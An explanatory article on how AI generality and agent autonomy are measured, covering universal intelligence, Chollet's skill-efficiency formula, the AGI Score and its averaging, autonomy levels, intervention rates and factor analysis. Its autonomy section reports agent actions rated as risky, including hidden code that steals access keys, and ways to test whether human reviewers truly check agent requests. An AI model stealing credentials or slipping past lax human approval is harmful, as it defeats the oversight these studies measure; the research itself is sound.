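Testers would give a system a varied set of tasks for each faculty, such as reasoning or learning. An independent party should audit the tasks, which should be private so that the system cannot have seen the answers. A large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. The system's score for a faculty is the percentage of these people it outperforms. If it outperforms 800 of 1,000 people in reasoning and 300 in learning, it is at the 80th percentile in reasoning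 and the 30th in learning.

Burnell and colleagues expect a system that is below the median in any faculty to struggle with at least some real-world tasks. A system above the median in all ten would probably do well in many settings. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten. People who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others, so the share would be higher than that, but still less than half.

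Percentiles are easier to explain than ADeLe's levels, but they cannot distinguish between systems that outperform everyone, and neither can the Superhuman level in DeepMind's earlier grid. Percentile estimates near the top are also unreliable, because the 99th percentile in a sample of 1,000 people depends on the ten best. ADeLe's level 5 refers to an ability found in one person in 10,000, so a sample of 1,000 would usually include no one with it.

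Tools create another difficulty. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test no longer measures its memory. But removing the tools makes the test less like real use, and outsiders may not be able to separate a model from its built-in tools. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system and give people the same tools, while deciding for each test which tools make sense.

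So far the framework is a plan. Its published profiles describe three hypothetical systems, and good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* announced a public competition to design tests for five of the faculties. Researchers have not yet shown how much a weakness in a given faculty affects real work. A system that plans badly would presumably struggle with long projects, but nobody has measured the effect using these tests. *A Definition of AGI* reports results for real models on ten broad abilities, but combines them into a single score.

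## How can generality be given a number?

An ability profile shows where a system is strong and weak, but it doesn't measure how general the system is. To combine the scores into one number, someone has to decide which tasks to include and how much weight to give each.

### Universal intelligence

The most ambitious approach is to count every task a computer could set. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected informal definitions of intelligence and boiled them down to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is anything an agent can observe, act in and receive rewards from, such as a board game or a maze. The formula is

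universal intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

where V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the environment's complexity. Complexity is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes the environment.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Under the formula, each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

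Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they think intelligent agents should prefer simple explanations. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. A more complicated formula, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, also produces those four numbers but continues with 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct, and the weighting likewise gives higher scores to agents that expect the simpler pattern.

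The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so it has little weight in the score, and Deep Blue gets almost no reward in other environments. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher, because it can exploit simple patterns in a huge number of environments.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that the weights make an agent's score depend almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. Two agents that differ only in how they handle the more complex environments would get nearly the same score. Complexity also isn't the same as difficulty. Legg and Hutter give the example of a very complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

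Nobody can calculate the score exactly. Finding the shortest program for an environment would mean ruling out every shorter one, including programs that may never stop. No general method can determine which programs stop, and *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) gives this halting problem as the reason the measure is incomputable. Legg and Hutter suggested testing agents on randomly generated environments. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) develops a way to estimate the score, since the original definition is unsuitable for testing real agents directly.

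A more serious problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure length on a chosen "reference machine", an idealised computer. Switching to another machine changes every environment's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, but a change of ten bits can alter an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand. They acknowledged that a switch could change how agents rank, though they expected little effect on highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple.

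Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how large the effect can be in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, which proved that the score is "entirely subjective". In one of their examples, an agent's first action leads either to the maximum reward forever or to no reward ever. Someone can choose a reference machine that describes this environment so briefly that it gets 99.9% of the total weight. Every agent then scores either at least 0.999 or at most 0.001, depending on that action. A similar construction can give almost the highest possible score to any agent whose behaviour a program can compute, including one that does nothing.

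Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural. One could exclude them by allowing only machines that are easy to simulate on some trusted machine, but someone would still have to choose that machine.

### Efficiency at learning new skills

François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzle benchmarks, rejects one absolute scale for all possible minds. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that a measure of intelligence needs a defined range of tasks, and that tasks relevant to humans are the only range we can meaningfully assess at present.

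Chollet also objects to measuring skill alone. Developers can "buy" high performance on almost any task by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited practice, and this says little about how the system would handle something new. Chollet instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. Each task contributes roughly

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

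and the measure is the average over all tasks in the range. If a system reaches the required skill only some of the time, its score falls in proportion.

The three quantities in the fraction are all relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task well enough. Priors are the share of that solution already in the system before training. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives during training. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that neither the initial system nor the simplest perfect answer to the training examples supplies. (The paper at one point describes this as the share they do supply, but its formula gives the opposite.)

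Suppose a solution is 100 bits long. Two systems start with 20 of those bits and take the same lessons, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.5. The fast learner takes in 30 bits of relevant information. The slow learner has to see the same information several times to learn it, and because the information is still new to it each time, its experience adds up to 80 bits. With equal skill and value, the fast learner scores 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1 and the slow one scores 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. A system that started with the whole solution would have nothing left to generalise and would score 0, however well it performed.

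The formula accounts for breadth by averaging over tasks, so the result depends on which tasks are included and on the "value" of each. Chollet calls these values subjective. In a humanlike measure, tasks that don't matter to people would have a value of zero. The formula also uses the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly.

The ARC benchmarks are a practical substitute. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game-like environment in the newest one has at least six levels, and a system's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people who are also seeing the environment for the first time. Blindly trying every option takes many actions, so it gets a low score. In March 2026 the best AI systems scored below 1%, while people could solve every environment.

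Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100%, though only with a special set-up like the one behind GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%. Set-up also affects other models' scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the model could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories.

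These scores capture only part of Chollet's formula. Reasoning between moves does not count as an action, so a system can reason for any length of time without lowering its score. GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7% with the standard test software cost about $26,000, according to ARC Prize. The score also doesn't account for what a model learned beforehand, and today's language models have far more knowledge than people are born with. Chollet wrote in 2019 that such a test should assume only that inborn knowledge, such as a basic grasp of objects, small numbers, geometry and goals, and that nobody should use it on systems with more built-in knowledge.

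Prior practice has probably raised scores on the older ARC puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a test in which Gemini 3 used the benchmark's code for colours, writing green as 3 and magenta as 6, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. The foundation believes that leading models had trained on so many similar puzzles, some possibly generated automatically, that they had less need to adapt. *PotARCin* (2026) raises a related doubt about the first set of puzzles, which is now nearly saturated, because a model may answer one correctly without having learned a rule that it can reuse in closely related ones.

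### Evenness across difficulty

A third kind of measure is based on which tasks a system can already do, not on how it learns. A team of AI researchers and psychologists published the method in 2021 to separate generality from capability.

Measuring evenness by how much a system's scores vary between tasks can mislead, because the result depends on how the questions are grouped. The team gives an example in which two agents each answer 15 of 24 questions correctly. With the questions grouped into six tasks, the first agent's scores vary little between tasks and the second's vary a lot, so the first looks more general. But the second agent gets the easy questions right and fails as they become harder, while the first fails at all levels of difficulty because it cannot do one whole kind of question. Grouping the same questions differently would have revealed this.

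The team therefore calls an agent fully general if it can do every task up to some difficulty. As in ADeLe, capability is the area under a curve of the agent's success rate at each level of difficulty. The other two quantities are

spread = √(capability × (2 × average difficulty of successes − capability))

generality = 1 / spread

If an agent solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder, the average difficulty of its successes is 2.5. Twice that equals its capability of 5, so the spread is zero. If the agent instead fails some of the easier tasks and solves some harder ones, the average rises, and so does the spread.

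The table compares three agents on a test with difficulties from 0 to 10. They all have a capability of 5.

| Agent solves | Average difficulty of successes | Spread | Generality | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| everything up to 5, nothing harder | 2.5 | 0 | infinite | 1 |
| half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| everything from 5 to 10, nothing easier | 7.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 | −1 |

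The last column uses a version that runs from −1 to 1, which avoids infinite values and makes tests with different difficulty scales easier to compare. It equals 1 − spread² / (capability × (highest difficulty − capability)).

The team applied the metric to people, animals and machines:

- 496 people solved mazes of varying difficulty. Their mean normalised generality was 0.31, and about 13% of them scored below zero, which means they tended to fail on the easier mazes.
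- 48 people continued series of letters and averaged 0.45. Two programs based on arithmetic progressions were quite capable, but less general than most of the people. They solved some hard series that followed their pattern and missed easy ones that didn't.
- People were more general than macaques and six neural networks at recognising distorted images.
- Ten rats had to tell new smells from up to 71 they had met before. Most of them had low generality, with success rates that barely depended on how many smells they had to remember.

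People did not always come out ahead. On one set of tasks in which the agent learns from rewards, the machines were more general.

The correlation between capability and generality was 0.92 for image recognition but only 0.03 for mazes. The image recognition figure may be too high, because the test covered a narrow range of difficulty. In most of the data, the more capable agents were no less general than the others.

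The metric uses a rather unusual definition of breadth. It measures whether an agent reliably solves tasks below a certain difficulty, regardless of how different those tasks are from one another. A chess engine tested only on chess problems could therefore have perfect generality. In one of the team's experiments, 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species had a mean normalised generality of 0.75, well above the figure for people solving mazes.

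Under one common assumption about the curve's shape, spread equals the curve's standard deviation, so a steeper curve means higher generality. Measured generality also depends on how well the difficulty scale fits the agent. If the scale reflects what is hard for people, but different things are hard for an AI system, the curve will look flatter and the system less general.

Normalised generality also depends on the range of difficulties in the test. Suppose tasks with difficulties from 10 to 20 were added to the test in the table, and the agent that solves half the tasks at every difficulty up to 10 solved none of the new ones. Its spread would still be 5, but its normalised generality would rise from 0 to 0.67.

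### The AGI Score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al.) counts an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It divides cognitive ability into ten domains based on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each domain is worth 10% of the AGI Score, and 100% means AGI.

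The published scores date from October 2025, so they describe models that newer ones have since overtaken. The table gives them in percentage points.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
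| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The zero for memory storage means that neither model could reliably remember in a later session what it had learned in an earlier one, such as the name of a person it had talked to the day before. Users can work around this by giving a model very long texts to read each session. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", because it uses strong working memory to make up for a missing ability and can make the system look more general than it is.

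The paper describes tasks and gives examples, and anyone can score a system by trying them on it and judging the results, without an automatic test. This makes it harder for developers to train for particular questions, but two people may give the same system different scores.

Each domain also contains smaller weights. Planning and quickly moving a mouse pointer are each worth 1% of the total. Recognising speech is worth 4%, as much as planning, pointer movement, musical judgment and a sense of rhythm combined. The team writes that its weights are one of many possible configurations and that the results depend on them.

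### How an average hides a zero

The AGI Score is an arithmetic mean, so strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage, and they recommend publishing the ten domain scores as well.

Other kinds of average give low scores more weight. The geometric mean of ten scores is the tenth root of their product, so one zero makes it zero. The harmonic mean, 10 divided by the sum of 1/score, gives low scores even more weight.

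| Scores in ten domains | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| nine at 100, one at 10 | 91 | 79 | 53 |
| nine at 100, one at 1 | 90 | 63 | 9 |
| nine at 100, one at 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain. The three means in the table belong to one family:

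mean with exponent p = (average of score^p)^(1/p)

The arithmetic mean has p = 1 and the harmonic mean has p = −1, while the geometric mean is the limit as p approaches 0. Fourati avoids choosing one of them by averaging the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. This "coherence" score is 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. (Fourati's figures for GPT-5 have an arithmetic mean of 58%, not 57%.)

Fourati also reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, although GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage should make the mean zero. The 16% comes from replacing zeros with one millionth of full marks. If the replacement value were a thousand times smaller, the geometric mean would be 8%. The coherence score is much less sensitive to the replacement value and would still be about 22% if zeros were not replaced.

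Developers can reach very different priorities depending on which approach they use. Raising GPT-5's memory storage score from 0% to 30% would increase its arithmetic mean by only three points, but would raise its geometric mean from 16% to about 55%. If missing memory cripples a system in most kinds of work, which can't be determined from the formula, the geometric mean better reflects how much that improvement is worth.

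As support, Fourati notes that the coherence scores are close to results on hard reasoning tests. GPT-5 got 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version, and GPT-4 got about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. This is weak evidence, because the percentage on a puzzle test depends on how hard its makers made the puzzles, and there is no reason for it to equal a measure of balance across ten abilities.

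The same problem affects Fourati's second example, which applies the method to 17 benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro's coherence score of 67% is almost three times GPT-5's, but the two figures come from different sets of tests, so their ratio doesn't measure how much more general Gemini 3 Pro is. The table gives the three means for two other models, calculated from the same 17 results.

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
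|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 58 | 40 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57 | 42 | 17 |

GPT-5.1 scored higher on 13 of the 17 benchmarks and leads on the arithmetic mean, but it trails on the other two means. This is partly due to a real weakness in understanding computer screens, where it scored 3.5% on a test and Claude scored 36.2%. About two-thirds of the gap between the harmonic means comes from a very hard mathematics contest on which GPT-5.1 scored 1.0% and Claude 1.6%. Both models scored at least 87% on another mathematics competition, so neither was weak at mathematics in general. Under a strict mean, a low score counts as a gap in a system's abilities even when the test was too hard for everyone. The 2021 metric avoids this error by taking difficulty into account.

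### Dividing and weighting the tasks

GPT-5's AGI Score can change a great deal without any change in the model. The table recalculates the total from the published results.

| Weighting | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal domains | 27 | 57 |
| Knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning at 20% each, the other six sharing 20% | 39 | 79 |
| Memory (three domains), vision and hearing at 16% each, the other five at 4% each | 18 | 44 |
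| Mathematics split into its five subjects, making 14 equal domains | 31 | 69 |

Each of these weightings is plausible. An employer who needs written reports might prefer the second, and someone designing a household robot might prefer the third. The last row treats arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus as separate abilities, which involves no opinion about their importance. GPT-5 had full marks in all five.

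Strict means are even more sensitive to how one divides the domains, because finer divisions expose more zeros. GPT-5 scored 70% in on-the-spot reasoning but 0% in one part of it, working out an unstated rule from feedback. When Fourati took a weighted geometric mean of the parts, again with a tiny number in place of the zero, the 70% fell to 19%. Its auditory processing score fell from 60% to about 1%. If skills were divided finely enough, every system would score near zero, and so would people, since almost everyone has some small thing they cannot do.

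Taking the domains from psychology makes the choice less arbitrary, but the theory behind them describes how abilities vary among people. The abilities of AI systems may not divide up the same way.

ARC-AGI-3 uses a more principled test of whether two tasks are really different. Two environments are probably too similar if one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs joined together. This test would stop someone from adding weight to a skill by including many copies of the same task. It wouldn't determine how much weight each distinct task should get, though, and the length of a program still depends on the programming language, as it does in universal intelligence.

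Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten domains, so no weighting can put GPT-4 ahead overall. But GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each scored higher on some of the 17 benchmarks, so either can come out ahead if the benchmarks it did better on carry enough weight.

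## How can autonomy be measured by degree?

The word "autonomy" covers three different quantities: what a system could do without help (possible autonomy), what its developers and users permit it to do without help (permitted autonomy), and what it does without help in everyday use (actual autonomy).

At the start of 2026, what Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, could do alone differed greatly from what it was allowed to do and what it did in use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models Claude Code ran on, could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. That figure measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model runs. By default, though, users had to approve each action. In use, the agent typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question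 or was stopped by the user.

The autonomy an agent is given need not match its ability. The backup script described earlier runs unsupervised, while a far more capable agent may have to consult its user before every step. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) therefore defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement.

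### Levels of autonomy

Graded scales of automation go back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remote-controlled undersea work, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). Recent AI schemes have five or six levels, closer to the car industry's scale for self-driving. The table compares three of them.

| Level | Morris and colleagues: the AI's role | Feng and colleagues: the user's role | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: what the system does alone |
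|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no AI | – | nothing |
| 1 | tool | operator | one task |
| 2 | consultant | collaborator | a range of tasks, with a person ready to take over |
| 3 | collaborator | consultant | most tasks, with human input on critical decisions |
| 4 | expert | approver | all tasks in certain circumstances |
| 5 | agent | observer | all tasks, without oversight |

The first two schemes are easy to confuse because both have a "consultant" level. It is level 2 in the first scheme, where the consultant is the AI, and level 3 in the second, where the consultant is the user.

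Feng and colleagues illustrate their levels with an agent that is asked for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. The request and the agent's model and tools are the same at every level. At level 1 the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms. At level 2 the user and the agent divide the work, and the user can take over any part of it. At level 3 the agent does the research and asks for the user's views, but the user can only send it messages. At level 4 the agent asks the user only when it needs something like a password or a sign-off. At level 5 the user can only watch the logs or switch the agent off until it delivers the finished report.

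Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their levels of autonomy from the car industry's. Their ratings depend on what counts as one of the system's tasks. They put AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, at level 3 because people have to start the games and deal with technical faults. If its only task is choosing moves, it needs no help and would seem to belong at level 4.

Real products often don't fit on one level. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the user-role levels to 30 products, using public information without testing them. It placed ordinary ChatGPT conversations at level 1 and ChatGPT's "deep research" mode at levels 3 to 5. HubSpot's business agents are at levels 1 to 3 while a customer is setting them up, but at level 5 once they run automatically, for instance whenever a database changes.

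### Scoring an agent's code

An agent's software partly determines how much autonomy it is permitted. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Measuring AI agent autonomy* to score the code without running the agent, which costs less and avoids the risk of damage during the test. They tried this on applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for combining language models into agents. Each application is scored as having lower, middle or higher autonomy on five attributes, two concerning its impact and three concerning human oversight.

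| Attribute | Lower | Middle | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | conversation only | ready-made tools | can run any code |
| Environment | limited internet, memory or computing power | cannot directly alter the machine it runs on | open access to the internet and that machine |
| Coordination between agents | fixed in advance | flexible, but limited in length | unlimited |
| Human in the loop | always consults the user | consults the user about when to stop | never consults the user |
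| Observability | dashboards or explanations for users | logs | no logs |

An evaluator can read some of these scores from a single setting. For example, AutoGen's setting for human input can be "always", "terminate" or "never".

Three researchers scored ten applications. Eight could run any code, and seven never consulted the user once they were running. The researchers' overall agreement was 0.64, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed fairly well about human involvement (0.65) but poorly about actions (0.30), partly because developers can add their own tools, which makes the applications harder to review.

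The five scores can rank two systems differently. GPT-Academic can run any code on an unprotected machine but always consults its user, while AutoTx never consults its user but has only ready-made tools and runs in a protected environment. Which of the two is more autonomous depends on how much weight one gives to impact relative to oversight, and Cihon and colleagues do not combine the scores into a total.

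Code inspection also misses how the people and the model behave. A setting that forces an agent to ask for approval doesn't ensure that anyone reads the request. Some applications have one agent that consults the user and several others that work without consulting anyone, so a step for human input in the code may be weak evidence of human oversight.

### Counting how much help a system needs

Counting human interventions gives a finer scale than levels do. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) studies agents that need human approval for any action they cannot show complies with a security policy. It measures the share of tasks an agent completes with at most k approvals per task. Suppose an agent completes 40 of 100 tasks with no approvals, 65 with at most one, and 80 with no limit. Its ordinary success rate is 80%, and its success rate without human help is 40%. An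 update that raises the 40% to 60% and leaves the 80% unchanged makes the agent more autonomous but no better at the tasks. The method assumes that the person would approve every request, so it measures how often the agent needs approval but not whether human judgement improves the result.

*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), which covers AI systems for chemistry, suggests reporting a ratio alongside the level:

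human-intervention rate = mandatory human checks / consequential decisions

Two laboratory systems may both be at level 3 and require five human checks per project. If the first makes 10 consequential decisions per project and the second makes 100, their rates are 0.5 and 0.05 checks per decision. Someone has to judge which decisions are consequential, and a developer could lower the rate by counting minor ones as well.

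Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a person or another AI system can help the agent. The agent first attempts the tasks alone. If its success rate is too low, the helper gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until the agent reaches the required rate. The least help the agent needs to reach that rate determines its autonomy level.

This test doesn't fully fit the definition of autonomy, because it measures how autonomous an agent can be as well as how autonomous it is designed to be. An agent that succeeds alone counts as level 5 in the test even if its users can pause and redirect it, which the description of level 5 excludes. The level also depends on the required success rate. An agent that succeeds at 85% of the tasks alone is at level 5 if the requirement is 80%, but at a lower level if it is 90%.

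### Equal intervention rates, unequal stakes

Suppose two office agents each carry out 120 actions an hour and stop twice an hour for a person to check their work. The first renames photographs in an archive, and a single command can undo everything it has done. The second pays suppliers' invoices, which average $400. Both take 60 actions between checks, so they are equally autonomous whether measured by interventions per hour or per action.

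If both agents start making mistakes straight after a check, the first will have misnamed 60 photographs by the next check, and the second will have sent $24,000 to the wrong accounts. To limit the possible loss to $2,000, the company would have to check the second agent after every five payments, or 24 times an hour. The chemistry ratio distinguishes the two agents, but not very helpfully. It is 2/120, or about 0.017, for the agent that pays invoices, and undefined for the one that renames photographs, because it makes no consequential decisions.

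Researchers disagree about whether the stakes of an agent's actions are part of its autonomy. Cihon and colleagues include them under the name "impact". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give them a separate scale called efficacy, from E.0 to E.5, which combines how much an agent can change its surroundings with whether those surroundings are simulated, physical, or reached only through people. AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools are both at autonomy level 3, but AlphaGo can affect only a game (E.1), while Claude can operate a computer (E.3). The agent that pays invoices doesn't fit neatly into any of the three kinds of surroundings, since it moves real money without going through a person or touching a physical object.

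Even so, separate scores are more useful than a combined one. A company can cap the size of payments without adding checks, or add checks without changing the cap, and a combined score would not show which it had done.

Anthropic also rated autonomy and risk separately when it studied how its customers use agents. Claude scored 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a program or sending a message) from 1 to 10 on each, and Anthropic averaged the scores for groups of similar actions.

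| Group of actions | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| routine checks that a computer system is working | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| hidden code that steals access keys | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| automatic meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest actions, including data theft, were security tests. The ratings are also better for comparing actions than for judging any one of them, because Claude had no fixed criteria for each number.

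### What people let agents do

To measure autonomy in practice, Anthropic timed how long Claude Code worked in each turn, from start until it stopped for any reason. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat.

Two other measures seem to contradict each other. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with every action automatically approved in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 did so in more than 40%. By that measure, experienced users allow more autonomy. But they also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced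 users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. (People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more willing to trust it from the start.)

Anthropic found a similar pattern among companies that build their own products on Claude. A person was involved in some way in 87% of the tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. But Anthropic also could not see whether someone reviewed the work later.

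Independent data now cover some of the same ground. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. These are the results for Claude Code:

| Measure | Anthropic | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn | about 45 seconds | about 20 seconds |
| 99.9th percentile turn | about 42 minutes, after the peak | 55 minutes |
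| User interrupts | 5% to 9% of turns, depending on experience | 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on who writes the code |
| Agent stops to ask for clarification | more often than users interrupt | about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupt |

In both studies, most turns are short and a very few last close to an hour. Their results conflict on whether the agent or the user is more likely to stop the work. The users differ, since few people publish their sessions, and the two teams may have counted questions differently.

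Measured autonomy also depends on what counts as an intervention. In SWE-chat, users interrupted about one turn in 20, but they objected to the finished work after about 46% of prompts, either correcting it or reporting that it had failed. They interrupted or objected half the time. The rate of objections was about the same whether the agent had written all the code that the user kept or none of it, so an agent can do nearly all the work and still often need correcting.

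Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A program listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Claude Code was highly autonomous in carrying out work but much less so in choosing it, a difference that running times and interruption rates don't show.

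### The same model in different hands

Autonomy is a joint property of a system, its users and its setting, so the same model can have different degrees of autonomy. Anthropic found that Claude took about five actions per prompt from novices and about 12 per prompt from experts. Part of that gap exists because experts do different work. With the type and value of the task, the user's occupation, the month and the model family held constant, each step up a five-point expertise scale still added about 9% to the number of actions, or roughly 41% from bottom to top.

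A change in the product can have a larger effect. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). An automated check now reviews each action, so the user no longer has to. The number of sessions run without manual approval would rise sharply after that date, even if the model and people's trust in it stayed the same.

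Running time is also ambiguous because a long turn may mean that the user trusts the agent, that the task is hard or that the agent is slow. Anthropic offers a version of Opus 4.6 that produces output 2.5 times faster than the standard one. If producing output takes up all of a 45-minute turn, the faster version finishes the same work in 18 minutes and so appears less autonomous. Splitting work among several agents at once also shortens turns, and new users with simpler requests can lower the average even if existing users don't change their habits.

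Anthropic noticed that the longest turns grew smoothly, without a jump at each new model, and took this as a sign that greater capability was not the only cause. That inference is reasonable, but the chart shows seven-day averages and users may switch to a new model over time, both of which would make a jump look more gradual.

Anthropic also concluded that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, partly because METR's figure of nearly five hours is much longer than 42 minutes. It warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. For example, if an agent works seven times as fast as a person, a task that takes a person five hours takes the agent 43 minutes, about as long as the longest turns. Most turns are far shorter, but this may only mean that most requests are small. Better evidence would come from giving agents more freedom on the same tasks and seeing whether the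 results got worse.

Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", in which an independent body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate if any of these changed. The certificate would not cover how carefully the user supervises the agent, which can change the actual level. If an agent needs approval for each payment and the user approves everything without looking, the agent is in practice making the payments on its own.

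Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approved 97% of requests for permission, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Most requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they look closely at some things.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests ways to test whether reviewers actually check an agent's requests before approving them. Evaluators can record how long reviewers take to approve requests and how often they edit or reject them. They can also plant a plainly wrong request, block the action to prevent harm, and see whether the reviewer notices. If reviewers approve most of the planted requests, the agent's actual autonomy is higher than its settings suggest.

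## Is there one general ability behind the scores, or several?

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model one number, while ADeLe gives it 18. One number is enough only if models that score higher in one area, such as mathematics, usually score higher in others, such as coding and reading. Psychologists have long asked whether the same is true of people. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, as Krakauer (2026) recounts in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Spearman proposed a single general intelligence, g, to explain this.

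### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities that could account for the correlations between tests. A correlation is 1 when the scores on two tests rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 when they have no such relationship. Suppose 200 models take four tests, with these invented correlations:

| | Algebra | Physics | Coding | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
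| Algebra | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Physics | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Coding | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| History | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

A test's loading is its correlation with a single underlying factor. If the tests have nothing else in common, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 for algebra, 0.8 for physics, 0.7 for coding and 0.6 for history reproduce every correlation in the table, so one factor could explain them all. For example, the correlation between algebra and physics is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

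We can calculate the loadings from the correlations in the table. Algebra's squared loading is 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56, or 0.81. Using history instead of coding gives 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48, which is also 0.81. If coding and history correlated at 0.80 instead of 0.42, calculations like these would disagree, and we would need a second factor shared by those two tests.

A squared loading is the share of a test's variance (how much the models' scores differ) that the factor explains. The four squared loadings average 57.5%. Principal component analysis, a related method, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance. Here the first component captures 67%, which is higher because it also includes some variation specific to single tests. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not directly comparable.

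Real correlations never fit perfectly, so researchers need a rule for how many factors to keep. A common one is parallel analysis, in which they repeat the calculation on random numbers and keep only the factors that are larger than those from the random numbers.

### The first studies of language models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors in the results of 29 models on 27 tasks. The researchers interpreted these as comprehension (33% of the variance), language modelling (predicting the next piece of text; 31%) and reasoning (17%). The fit was poor, as one would expect with so few models, but a Bayesian method better suited to small samples gave much the same factors.

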